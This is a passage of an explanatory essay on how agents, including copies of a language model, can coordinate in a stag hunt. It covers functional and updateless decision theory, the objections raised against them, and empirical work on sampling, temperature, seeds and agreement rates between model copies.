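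Even then, the estimate may not apply to an agent that reasons its way to stag. If A usually hunts hare and its few stag choices come from random sampling, they are weak evidence of what B would do if A found a good argument for stag. A better test would be to select the games in which A changed its mind because of an argument that B could also find, and count how often B changed its mind too. Such cases may be scarce, since an agent that hunts stag in three games out of a hundred would have to play more than 3,000 to produce a hundred stag choices, whatever their cause.

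## Similar but not identical agents in functional and updateless decision theory

A hunter that uses evidential decision theory can misjudge its partner when its own rare stag choices happen by chance. Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) avoid this by starting from the computation that produces the choice. Both give a clear answer for exact copies. For agents that run similar but different programs, the answer depends on questions that remain open in both theories.

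### Choosing the output of a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare an agent and its twin to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees one display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be confident that the other will too, even if the calculators have different designs and neither affects the other. The paper calls this relation "subjunctive dependence" and distinguishes it from coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

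An agent that follows FDT treats its own decision as the result of a calculation. It goes through four steps.

1. It builds a model of the world that includes a variable for what its decision procedure returns, given its present information.
2. For each available act, it supposes that the procedure returns that act.
3. It changes everything in the model that depends on the procedure's result and leaves the rest alone.
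4. It chooses the act that leads to the best expected outcome.

The difference from the other theories is easiest to see in symbols. Let *V* be the agent's payoff and E its expected value. The operator "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable by hand and recalculates only what depends on it. Leaving out the agent's information, which is the same in each case,

- EDT maximises E(*V* | act = *a*)
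- CDT maximises E(*V* | do(act = *a*))
- FDT maximises E(*V* | do(output of the procedure = *a*))

EDT treats the agent's act as evidence about the copy's choice, while CDT varies the act and holds the copy's choice fixed. FDT varies the output of the decision procedure, which changes the act of every agent that runs the procedure on the same input. If two deterministic copies face the stag hunt with the same input, each gets 5 if the output is stag and 3 if it is hare, so FDT recommends stag.

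EDT also recommends stag here, except to an agent that is already certain it will hunt hare. An FDT agent that starts with that certainty can still work out that stag is worth 5.

Near-certainty can also mislead an evidential agent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone choosing between $1 and $100 who knows that, very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses her choice, and that she must pay $1,000 for a medical check if this happens. If she believes she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has hit her. Under EDT, she therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief.

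The same problem can arise in a stag hunt. Suppose each copy's choice flips by accident 1% of the time, independently of the other's. If a hunter is more than about 98.5% sure that its reasoning will end in hare, EDT recommends hare, because if the hunter did choose stag, that would too often be an accident its partner did not share. An FDT agent instead supposes that the reasoning itself ends in stag, and it chooses stag because the expected payoff is then 4.93, compared with 2.97 if the reasoning ends in hare.

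### Choosing a plan

Under UDT, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, an agent chooses a plan that assigns an act to every input it might receive. It ranks plans by the payoff it would expect before receiving any input. Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT for single acts but prefer a version that selects plans.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* illustrates updatelessness with a bet. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100, and on heads it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying only loses you money. But before the toss, the plan to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays.

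For exact copies with the same input, a plan to hunt stag on that input yields 5 each and a plan to hunt hare yields 3, so UDT recommends stag too. Its recommendation can differ from EDT's when the hunters receive information about each other. In another of Oesterheld's stories, a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting the players of Hofstadter's game tells one of them that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The prediction comes true because the others get similar news and defect in response.

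Suppose a reliable forecaster tells each of two copies that the other will hunt hare. If the copies update on this forecast, they both hunt hare and get a payoff of 3 each. If they instead plan to hunt stag whatever they hear, a reliable forecaster will predict stag, and they get 5 each. This plan works only if the partner has it too. An agent that wrongly took its partner for a copy would ignore an accurate forecast of hare, hunt stag alone, and get nothing.

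### When two programs run the same function

Two agents' choices are logically correlated if they come from the same or related computations, so that supposing one choice changes what to expect of the other. Oesterheld points out that "correlation" here refers to degrees of belief. Two programs that always hunt stag show no statistical correlation, because neither ever varies, but someone who did not know what they would do could learn about one from the other.

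Two agents can make the same choice even if neither choice depends on the other. A program that prints "stag" whatever the payoffs agrees with any agent that hunts stag, but it would still print "stag" if the agent's reasoning had led to hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that mistakes an unconditional cooperator for its copy gets 2 by cooperating when it could have had 3 by defecting. In the stag hunt, the same mistake doesn't lower the agent's payoff, because stag is the best reply to a program that always hunts stag.

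The simplest case of different code is one algorithm written in two programming languages. If B's program is a faithful translation of A's, the two compute the same function, like the calculators with different designs, and FDT recommends stag. A commenter on *I want to review FDT, are my criticisms legitimate* says that a decision theory should recognise functional equivalence even between dissimilar algorithms.

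The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is no fact about whether two physical devices run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign when ours shows none and omits it when ours shows one. If the sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each sum, but if it means "positive" there, the calculator computes the same thing as ours.

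Hunters' outputs are easier to interpret because what matters is which animal each one hunts, regardless of the symbol its program prints. But MacAskill adds that on almost all accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once. The researcher Abram Demski, who defends FDT in a reply to MacAskill, agrees that this is one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account. He thinks the problem extends well beyond FDT, since anyone who holds that minds are computations needs facts about which computations are running.

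Two programs can use the same algorithm but break ties differently. Both estimate the expected values of hunting stag and hare and choose the higher, but if the values are equal, A chooses stag and B chooses hare. If both put the chance that their partner hunts stag at exactly 60%, the values are equal and A hunts stag alone. The programs therefore compute different functions, even though they act alike at every other shared estimate.

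FDT's recommendation to A then depends on which variable A sets. If A sets the result of the comparison, which the two programs share, B's choice changes with A's, so hunting stag is worth 5 and hunting hare is worth 3. If A sets the output of its whole program, as the formula literally requires, B's choice doesn't change, because it is on a separate branch of the calculation. A should then hunt stag only if it is already more than 60% confident that B will, just as a causal agent should. The first approach seems more sensible, but nothing in FDT selects it.

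FDT's recommendation is even harder to determine when different algorithms usually agree. Suppose A calculates expected payoffs, B repeats whatever worked in the most similar past case, and they have made the same choice in 95% of past games. If B hunts stag more than 60% of the time in games like this one, A can hunt stag without considering why they agree. But if each hunts stag only half the time, the reason matters to an FDT agent. An evidential agent could take 95% as the probability that B will match its choice, and value stag at 4.75. An FDT agent has to decide how much of the agreement is due to dependence between their choices. If it assumes none is, it values stag at 2.5 and hunts hare. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that B's choice would follow its own, and that B otherwise hunts stag half the time, it values stag at 3.75 and hunts stag.

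MacAskill illustrates this difficulty with a version of Newcomb's problem in which Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Someone could then predict your choice from your nationality without running anything like your algorithm. FDT would seem to ignore this connection between your choice and the prediction, and recommend taking both boxes. Demski replies that there may be a reason for such a regularity. If a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that affects how they choose, supposing that you choose differently might mean supposing that those Scots do too. Dependence would then be a matter of degree, but FDT would still need a way to measure it.

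### Supposing what mathematics rules out

If a deterministic procedure returns stag on some input, it is mathematically impossible for it to return hare on that input, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal anything but 7336. An agent that runs the procedure has to suppose this impossibility to evaluate hare. Such suppositions are called logical counterfactuals, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for evaluating them. Their formula requires a ready-made graph of what depends on what, and they describe working out this graph from evidence as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

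The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, explains why he asked for major revisions when he refereed the paper for a journal. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption. If the procedure actually returns stag, then "if the procedure returned hare, B would hunt hare" would be true, but so would "if the procedure returned hare, B would hunt stag". Schwarz also asks whether an agent can suppose a different result for one problem while holding the procedure's results for others fixed. If it cannot, the value of hunting stag might depend on what the procedure would then do in very different situations.

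Yudkowsky and Soares answer that mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved claims, even though either the claim or its negation is likely to be a contradiction. An FDT agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how its partner's choice would change. Demski points to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. He concedes that it has so far produced something closer to EDT's conditional probabilities than to the counterfactuals FDT needs.

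He also argues that CDT has a similar gap, because it takes a causal graph as given. But as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, Pearl explained how to learn causal graphs from observation and experiment, and by 2017 nobody had done the same for logical dependence. A July 2026 post, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, still grants that FDT may be underdefined, and sketches a version meant to avoid the problems MacAskill and Schwarz identify.

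The gap matters little for exact copies, since any usable account would have to apply the supposition to another program running the same code on the same input. It matters much more for the programs with different tie-breaking rules, because without such an account we can't work out what else changes under the supposition.

### Bombs, blackmail and miserable parents

MacAskill and Schwarz also argue that FDT recommends absurd acts. In MacAskill's main example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that you would take the right one. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends the left box, because if your decision procedure returned "left", that box would almost certainly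 not contain a bomb.

MacAskill argues that this violates the basic principle that someone who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best one. Demski compares the person who burns to a gambler who has lost a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds. Taking the left box was still the best plan given the problem's stated probabilities.

Schwarz objects to FDT's recommendation to refuse a blackmailer who asks for $1 to keep a ruinous secret, because someone already facing the threat does better by paying, even if FDT agents receive fewer threats. He also describes a man who knows that having children will make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them despite the misery. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On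 Functional Decision Theory* accepts this result, arguing that an agent who values existing so highly does better by having children.

The bomb and blackmail examples are persuasive because the agent already knows the fact it treats as undecided. A hunter who chooses before learning the partner's choice knows no such fact, so these objections don't apply to hunting stag with a copy. They do apply to the updateless copies that ignore a forecast of hare.

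Schwarz would rather build agents that follow CDT and care about others. Twins who care equally about both prison sentences do better by staying silent, whatever the other does. Caring about each other helps hunters less, since they can still end up all hunting hare. MacAskill instead applies CDT separately to acts and to dispositions, so defecting can be the right act even for someone whose best disposition is to cooperate. In the stag hunt, if all the copies are disposed to hunt stag, then hunting stag is both the right act and the best disposition.

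*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, another post from July 2026, describes the debate as an impasse and suggests that FDT's supporters and academic decision theorists are pursuing different projects.

### Two updateless agents can still end at hare

According to Demski, UDT is optimal in a clear sense for a single player, because it selects the plan with the highest expected payoff under the player's prior, which is the set of probabilities the player holds before receiving any input. He adds that this optimality does not extend to games with several players. Exact copies avoid this problem because choosing a plan for one chooses it for both.

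Now suppose that A and B are both updateless but have different code, and that neither treats the other's plan as dependent on its own. Each then plans to hunt stag only if it assigns a prior probability of more than 60% to the other planning the same. Both planning stag and both planning hare are still equilibria, just as they are when the agents choose acts instead of plans.

Partial dependence can remove the hare equilibrium if it is strong enough. To choose stag, an agent whose prior gives its partner a 40% chance of planning stag needs more than a one-in-three chance that the partner's plan would change along with its own. Otherwise, it needs some other assurance, such as access to the partner's source code, which some programs can use to prove how the partner will act.

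Oesterheld's work on cooperation without contact shows why the stag hunt is difficult here. He considers agents in distant parts of the universe who can never interact but care what happens in each other's regions. He prefers to work with payoffs that split into a separate contribution from each agent. The prisoner's dilemma used for comparison has this form, since a player starts with 1, loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 if the other cooperates. The stag hunt lacks it because the effect of hunting stag depends on the partner's choice: a player gains 2 if the partner also hunts stag and loses 3 otherwise. Oesterheld warns that a perfect plan may have "catastrophic results" if it depends on others who don't follow it.

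Weak correlations can also add up when each agent's cooperation contributes separately. If an agent's cooperation raises the chance that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, it can expect ten million more cooperators. In the stag hunt, an agent has only one partner, and hunting stag is worthwhile only if that partner is more than 60% likely to do the same.

When plans depend on each other, Oesterheld suggests looking for a Schelling point, an option that stands out to everyone. This can help even uncorrelated agents. In the stag hunt, however, both actions stand out, stag as the best common action and hare as the safe one.

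### Errors that experience does not correct

Two agents that run different programs may know each other's code but be unable to work out in advance what it will return. Each then has to guess how likely the other is to hunt stag if it hunts stag itself, using clues such as a similar structure or a shared training method. There may be no fact that makes such a guess correct. If A predicts that B will hunt hare, A can check the prediction by seeing what B does. But A acts only once, so it never sees what B would have done if A had acted differently. If the programs are deterministic, it was mathematically impossible for A to act differently. Two agents could therefore predict everything they observe equally well and still disagree about how strongly they are correlated.

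If A estimates the correlation at 80% and B estimates it at 50%, A hunts stag alone and gets nothing. If both estimate it at 50%, both hunt hare, and each sees the other hunt hare as expected. They could play a thousand games without finding out that 50% was too low. An agent that overestimates the correlation hunts stag alone and can then lower its estimate. Experience in the stag hunt therefore corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates.

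Occasional random experiments do not solve this, because B would not make the same random choices as A even if it reasoned the same way. Conversation may not help either, because each agent has to judge what the other's words imply about the other's choice, and the two agents may judge this differently too.

Oesterheld is more optimistic that questions about correlation have correct answers. He expects the answers to follow from a full theory of how agents should learn and decide. They would probably depend on the agent's prior, in which case two agents with different priors could disagree without either making a mistake in reasoning.

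### What each agent has to believe about the other

In superrational cooperation between different agents, A hunts stag because it expects B to follow the same reasoning. This requires three things.

- A believes its choice and B's are linked strongly enough that B is more than 60% likely to hunt stag if A does.
- A's decision theory takes the link into account, as CDT does not.
- A believes that B takes the link into account too, and that B has reached a similar view of A from similar evidence.

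The third condition can fail even between two evidential agents. If A has seen a report that the two agents are similar and B has not, B may hunt hare while A hunts stag.

Oesterheld states that if an agent acts only for a certain reason, its act is no evidence about agents who reject that reason or have never thought of it. For example, someone who cooperates for superrational reasons learns nothing from that choice about what 19 players who make fun of superrationality will do. A player called Dennis also cannot decide that the rational rule is to cooperate "unless your name is Dennis", because every other player has the same motive to make an exception for themselves.

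Small doubts about these conditions can add up. Suppose A is 90% confident in each of the three conditions, that B takes the link into account, judges similarity as A does, and has similar evidence. If the conditions are independent and B hunts stag when all three hold but hare otherwise, B hunts stag with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, and A's expected payoff from hunting stag is 3.65. At 80% confidence in each, the probability falls to 0.51 and the expected payoff to 2.56.

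Oesterheld thinks the conditions usually fail between people on Earth, because people tend to have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. He is more confident that the conditions hold for near-copies that differ only in a childhood memory or in skill at basketball, or that receive the same letter in different fonts. Their choices remain strongly correlated as long as the differences don't affect their reasoning.

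Two agents can also satisfy the belief conditions by mistake. If A and B each wrongly think the other's choice depends on their own, both hunt stag and get 5. Neither would gain by switching, even after discovering the error.

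## How often copies of one language model choose alike

Two copies of a language model with the same prompt run the same computation, so the question of how programs with different code are related does not arise. They can still act differently, because each normally samples its output at random, independently of the other. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving a model the same prompt many times.

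### From a prompt to a choice

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains the four steps the model repeats to do this.

1. The model reads the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The software converts the scores into probabilities.
3. It draws one token at random, using those probabilities.
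4. It adds the token to the text and returns to the first step.

The second step depends on the temperature, a positive number *T* that controls how much chance matters. A token *i* with score *zᵢ* gets the probability

exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

where the sum runs over all tokens. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-support agent is most likely to look up the customer's order. The probability that it does so is 45% at a temperature of 2, 64% at 1 and 87% at 0.5, though the scores are the same each time.

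Suppose a model answers a stag hunt with one token, "stag" or "hare", and every other token has a negligible probability. If stag's score is 0.5 higher than hare's, the model chooses stag with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5/*T*)) at temperature *T*, which is 62% when *T* = 1.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they sample hundreds or thousands of tokens before choosing. The probability of choosing stag is then the total probability of all runs that end in stag. Two copies may write the same first sentence, sample different tokens in the second, and follow different arguments from there. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this matters more for agents than for chatbots, because a different token can lead an agent to take a different action.

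### What a shared distribution pays

Copies that each hunt stag with probability *p* and draw separately have the same expected payoff as any two players who randomize in this way:

5*p*² + 3(1 − *p*)

| *p* | Both hunt stag | One hunts stag alone | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 42% | 2.55 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 48% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 18% | 4.35 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 5 |

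If two copies always hunt hare, each gets a certain 3, and making them slightly more likely to hunt stag leaves both worse off. When each hunts stag with probability *p* = 0.1, each expects only 2.75. A copy gives up the certain 3 with probability *p*, but both hunt stag with probability *p*², which is much smaller when *p* is small. A developer who makes a model slightly more willing to trust its copies could therefore lower the copies' payoffs.

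When *p* is between 0.3 and 0.6, both copies gain if *p* rises for both of them. But a copy that could change only its own behaviour would do better to hunt hare, because its partner hunts stag less than 60% of the time.

Temperature affects the payoff by changing *p*. The table compares a model that scores stag 0.5 higher than hare with one that scores hare 0.5 higher than stag.

| Temperature | *p* if stag leads | Payoff | *p* if hare leads | Payoff |
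|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.89 | 0.44 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 3.07 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 3.48 | 0.27 | 2.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 4.50 | 0.08 | 2.80 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

At a temperature of 1, copies of the model that favours stag get barely more than they would by always hunting hare, because they often choose different actions. Another common setting, top-*p* sampling, can remove this randomness when the model strongly prefers one action. It keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to total at least a set threshold, such as 90%. At that threshold, a model that gives stag a probability of 92% would always hunt stag.

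### When one's own draw is evidence

If an agent knows the exact probability *p* that each copy hunts stag, its own sampled choice is no evidence about its copy's, just as one toss of a coin with a known bias is no evidence about the next. Its choice is evidence only if it is uncertain about *p*, because hunting stag is then a sign that *p* is high.

Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a probability with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Someone with a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution for *p* gives the next draw a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*) of being stag. Each observed stag adds 1 to *a*, and each observed hare adds 1 to *b*. Under Beta(1, 1), all values of *p* are equally likely. Someone who started with Beta(1, 1) and saw nine stags and nine hares would have Beta(10, 10), which is concentrated near 1/2.

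An agent with either distribution initially thinks its copy is 50% likely to hunt stag. If it counts its own choice of stag as one observation, as an evidential agent would, it reaches a probability of

(*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1)

| Belief about *p* | Chance of stag before | Chance of stag given one's own stag | Expected payoff from stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3.33 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 1/2 | 3/5 | 3 |
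| Beta(10, 10) | 1/2 | 11/21 | 2.62 |

An agent with a Beta(1, 1) prior should hunt stag, because choosing stag raises the probability that its copy does the same to 2/3, which is above the break-even probability. With a Beta(10, 10) prior, that choice raises the probability only to about 52%, so the agent should hunt hare. Mirror reasoning therefore has less effect on an agent that knows its own habits well.

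Knowledge of past choices can still favour stag if most of those choices were stag. An agent that started with a Beta(1, 1) prior and saw seven choices of stag and three of hare would have a Beta(8, 4) posterior. It would then expect its copy to choose stag with probability 2/3, before considering its own choice.

These calculations treat the agent's choice as a random draw. A choice based on an argument that its copy would also find is stronger evidence of what the copy will choose.

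### What a shared random seed changes

Computers usually draw random numbers with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence of numbers that look random. According to Hydari and Iqbal, the software selects a token by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities, taking the next number in the sequence, and picking the token whose segment contains it.

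Two copies with the same prompt and the same seed compute the same token probabilities and draw the same random number, so they pick the same token. Their texts and random number generators still match after that, so they pick the same next token, and so on to the end. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that demonstrates this with two copies of GPT-2, a small older model.

With a shared seed, neither copy ever hunts stag alone. Each expects

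5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 2*p*

At *p* = 0.3, each copy's expected payoff is 3.6 when they share one draw, compared with 2.55 when they draw separately. With a shared draw, any increase in the probability of choosing stag makes both copies better off. An agent that sees one copy's choice also learns the other's with certainty, even if it already knew *p* exactly.

People who run a model on their own machines can make its outputs repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for running language models, that accepts a seed for each request and gives repeatable outputs even at temperatures above 0. This version runs about 34% slower on average. Users of hosted models have fewer options. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user complains that the company's newer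 interface has no seed setting and that the company is phasing the setting out of the older one. The user adds that the setting never guaranteed identical outputs.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee a match

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. Two copies with the same prompt should then write identical text, so *p* should be either 0 or 1.

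In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He gave one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would be identical less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

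The differences come from rounding. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. He gives an extreme example in which adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A model's scores therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny changes can reverse the order of the top two tokens when their scores are close. The rest of the text may then differ too.

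He also wrote software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. With this software, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, it took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

Copies that run in different places can differ for further reasons. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that outputs at temperature zero also vary with the type and number of processors, though more precise arithmetic nearly eliminates the variation. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the routine that computes attention, the part of a model that combines information from different places in the text, and this altered the output on 39% to 55% of prompts. Two firms that host the same weights may therefore not be running exact copies, which is why Kundu and colleagues' definition of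 a copy includes the surrounding software.

Copies that write different texts can still make the same decision. If rounding errors made each copy of a stag-hunting model choose hare 1% of the time, independently of the other, each copy's expected payoff would still be 4.93. Rounding errors matter more when the model is almost indifferent between stag and hare, or when it reasons at length and reaches many points where two tokens are almost equally likely.

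Many users cannot set the temperature to zero anyway. *GPT-5 models*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message saying that a GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, and documentation from LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to models, says that Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any value but the default. Agents that use these models make random draws unless the provider prevents it.

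### How steady are choices between two options?

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models which of two responses to a task was better. Each model judged 29 pairs of responses 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. If a model gives its less common verdict on a pair 14% of the time, two runs agree about 76% of the time.

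Consistency varied widely between questions. Each model gave the same verdict all 50 times on about 30% of questions. On a similar share, more than 20% of its verdicts differed from its most common one, and on a few questions its verdicts split almost evenly. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and varied the order in which the models saw them, so the results reflect hard choices and perhaps some sensitivity to order. Answers are more consistent when a question has a correct answer. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), models gave the same answer in all three runs on 92.3% to 100% of questions, depending on the model.

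A model's *p* in a stag hunt could fall anywhere in this range. The model might always choose the same action, or it might rate the two actions about equally and split its choices almost evenly.

### Agreement with and without incentives

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest direct comparison of copies of a model with people. It measures the agreement rate, which is the probability that two independent draws give the same answer. For a single model, this is the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible answers.

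The researchers used 12 open questions, such as ones asking for a city, a colour or a month, in three versions. In the first, any valid answer would do. In the second, they promised the model a reward only if another language model gave the same answer, and in the third, only if the other model gave a different one. They put each version of each question to 16 models 50 times, giving 28,800 responses. They also recruited 301 people in the United States, who each answered all 12 questions in one version. Participants could earn a $1 bonus, and the researchers paired those in the second and third versions with other people.

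| Version | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive to match or differ | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

In every version, copies agreed far more often than people did. They also changed their choices in the direction the incentives favored, so their agreement does not come only from shared habits. The models chose the number 1 just 6% of the time when any number would do, compared with 79% when they needed to match.

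Copies did worst when they had to differ, as in the game of mismatching pennies. Two different models did much better, agreeing only 8% of the time. Copies agreed only 12% of the time when Ballestero and colleagues told them to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, so their failure wasn't due to a lack of possible answers.

Models also differed in how they responded to the incentives. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 61% of the time without an incentive, 85% when matching was rewarded and 12% when differing was rewarded. Copies of Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, agreed 92% or 93% of the time in all three versions. For three models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, agreement was lower when matching was rewarded than without an incentive. One reason may be that the prompts with incentives included an instruction to think thoroughly. Adding this instruction to the version without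 incentives lowered the average agreement rate from 57% to 45% among the 14 models still available. Extra reasoning can therefore make copies less alike, perhaps because it gives them more chances to diverge.

Ballestero and colleagues then varied how much the copies had in common. At each model's lowest temperature setting, copies agreed more often in all three versions, and at the highest setting they agreed less often. Copies also agreed less often when the researchers told each one to act as a person with a particular age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education, taken from the human participants. Neither change reversed the main result that models are better than people at matching and worse at differing.

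The researchers collected the main data in November 2025, and newer models have since replaced many of those they tested. The exact rates may have changed, but the effects of temperature and of mixing models follow from how models produce their choices.

### Why naming a city is not a stag hunt

In Ballestero and colleagues' matching game, every match gives the same payoff. Two copies that both say "Paris" do as well as two that both say "Tokyo", so their expected payoff depends only on how often they agree. The game also has no safe answer, so a copy that doubts its partner can only try harder to guess what the partner will say.

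In a stag hunt, matching on stag pays more than matching on hare, but a copy that is unsure what the other will do can choose hare. If each copy independently hunts stag with probability *p*, the agreement rate is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A model that hunts stag 30% of the time and one that hunts it 70% of the time therefore both have an agreement rate of 58%, the average for copies without incentives. But copies of the first model get an average of 2.55 each, compared with 3.35 for copies of the second.

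Copies that are good at finding an obvious common answer may still not settle on stag. When the models had to match on a letter of the alphabet, 50% of their answers were E, the most common letter in English, and 46% were A, the first letter. Both choices were sensible, but a pair that split between them got nothing. Copies could split between stag and hare in the same way.

Running the stag hunt itself under the conditions of use is more informative. If a model hunted stag in 80 of 100 runs, *p* would probably lie between 0.72 and 0.88, and two copies choosing independently would each have an expected payoff between 3.43 and 4.23.

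## When the copies see different prompts or have different roles

In most of those experiments, the copies received the same prompt, but deployed copies rarely do. Two agents running on one model usually have different system prompts (the instructions a company places before the conversation), different users and different notes from earlier sessions. They may also read the same facts in a different order. Any of these differences can change the probability that an agent hunts stag. Ballestero and colleagues' copies similarly agreed less often when each had its own human profile.

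### One model, two prompts

Agreement is therefore a property of two model-and-prompt pairs, not of a model alone. If one pair hunts stag with probability *p*, the other does so with probability *r*, and they draw separately, their agreement rate is

*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

Suppose an insurer tells one copy of a model to avoid losses, and that copy hunts stag with probability 0.4. An investment fund tells another copy to maximise returns, and that copy hunts stag with probability 0.95. If they choose independently, they make the same choice only 41% of the time, compared with 50% if each tossed a fair coin.

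| | Cautious copy | Bold copy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that its partner hunts stag | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Expected payoff from stag | 4.75 | 2 |
| Expected payoff from hare | 3 | 3 |
| Best reply | Stag | Hare |
| Expected payoff from its actual behaviour | 3.7 | 2.05 |

The cautious copy's best reply is to hunt stag and the bold copy's is to hunt hare, the opposite of what each usually does. If only the cautious copy switches to its best reply, it averages 4.75 and the bold copy averages 4.9. If only the bold copy switches, it gets 3 and the cautious copy's average falls to 1.8. If both switch, the cautious copy hunts stag alone and gets nothing.

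Knowing that they share weights could make it harder for the copies to coordinate. If each copy assumes that its partner is exactly like itself, including its prompt, the cautious copy expects a 40% chance of stag and hunts hare. The bold copy expects a 95% chance, hunts stag and gets nothing. A shared random seed doesn't guarantee a match either. If both copies answer with one token and use the same random number, the bold copy hunts stag alone whenever that number falls between 0.4 and 0.95.

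### Harmless differences and known differences

Some differences in the prompt don't matter. If one copy is player 1 and the other is player 2, and the model reasons and chooses the same way under either number, the copies are effectively identical for this game. But you can't tell from the payoffs alone which differences matter.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to name it. The players share a reward of 10 if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, but this takes 5 off their reward, leaving them with 5 if he then names it correctly. She can also signal without reducing the reward, by turning a light on or leaving it off, but Bob may misread the signal. Either player can instead end the game for a small reward.

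The researchers renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light", and separately translated the game into German. Both changes left the payoffs the same but affected how some models played. With the coloured lights, GPT models removed the wall more often, while the smaller Qwen3-14B removed it less often. Two copies may therefore play differently just because their users speak different languages.

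If both copies know both prompts, they can choose a plan that assigns an action to each prompt, as an agent using updateless decision theory would. The insurer's and the fund's copies have four possible plans, and only the one in which both hunt stag gives each of them 5. Each can work this out and hunt stag. In the mismatching game with pennies, two plans are equally good, so the copies also need to break the tie in the same way.

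The instructions may still prevent a copy from doing its part. If the cautious copy counts catching nothing as a loss of 2, it needs to be more than 71% confident that its partner will hunt stag, instead of 60%. It can still follow the plan if it trusts the bold copy that much. But if its instructions require it to always take a guaranteed payoff, it will hunt hare, and the bold copy should do the same.

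Unknown differences are harder to plan for. A plan can say what to do under every possible prompt, but its value depends on how likely each prompt is and whether a copy that received it would follow the plan. The weights do not provide this information. Suppose a hunter knows only that its partner behaves like either the cautious copy or the bold one. If the chance that it is the bold one is *s*, stag is better when

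0.4 + 0.55*s* > 0.6

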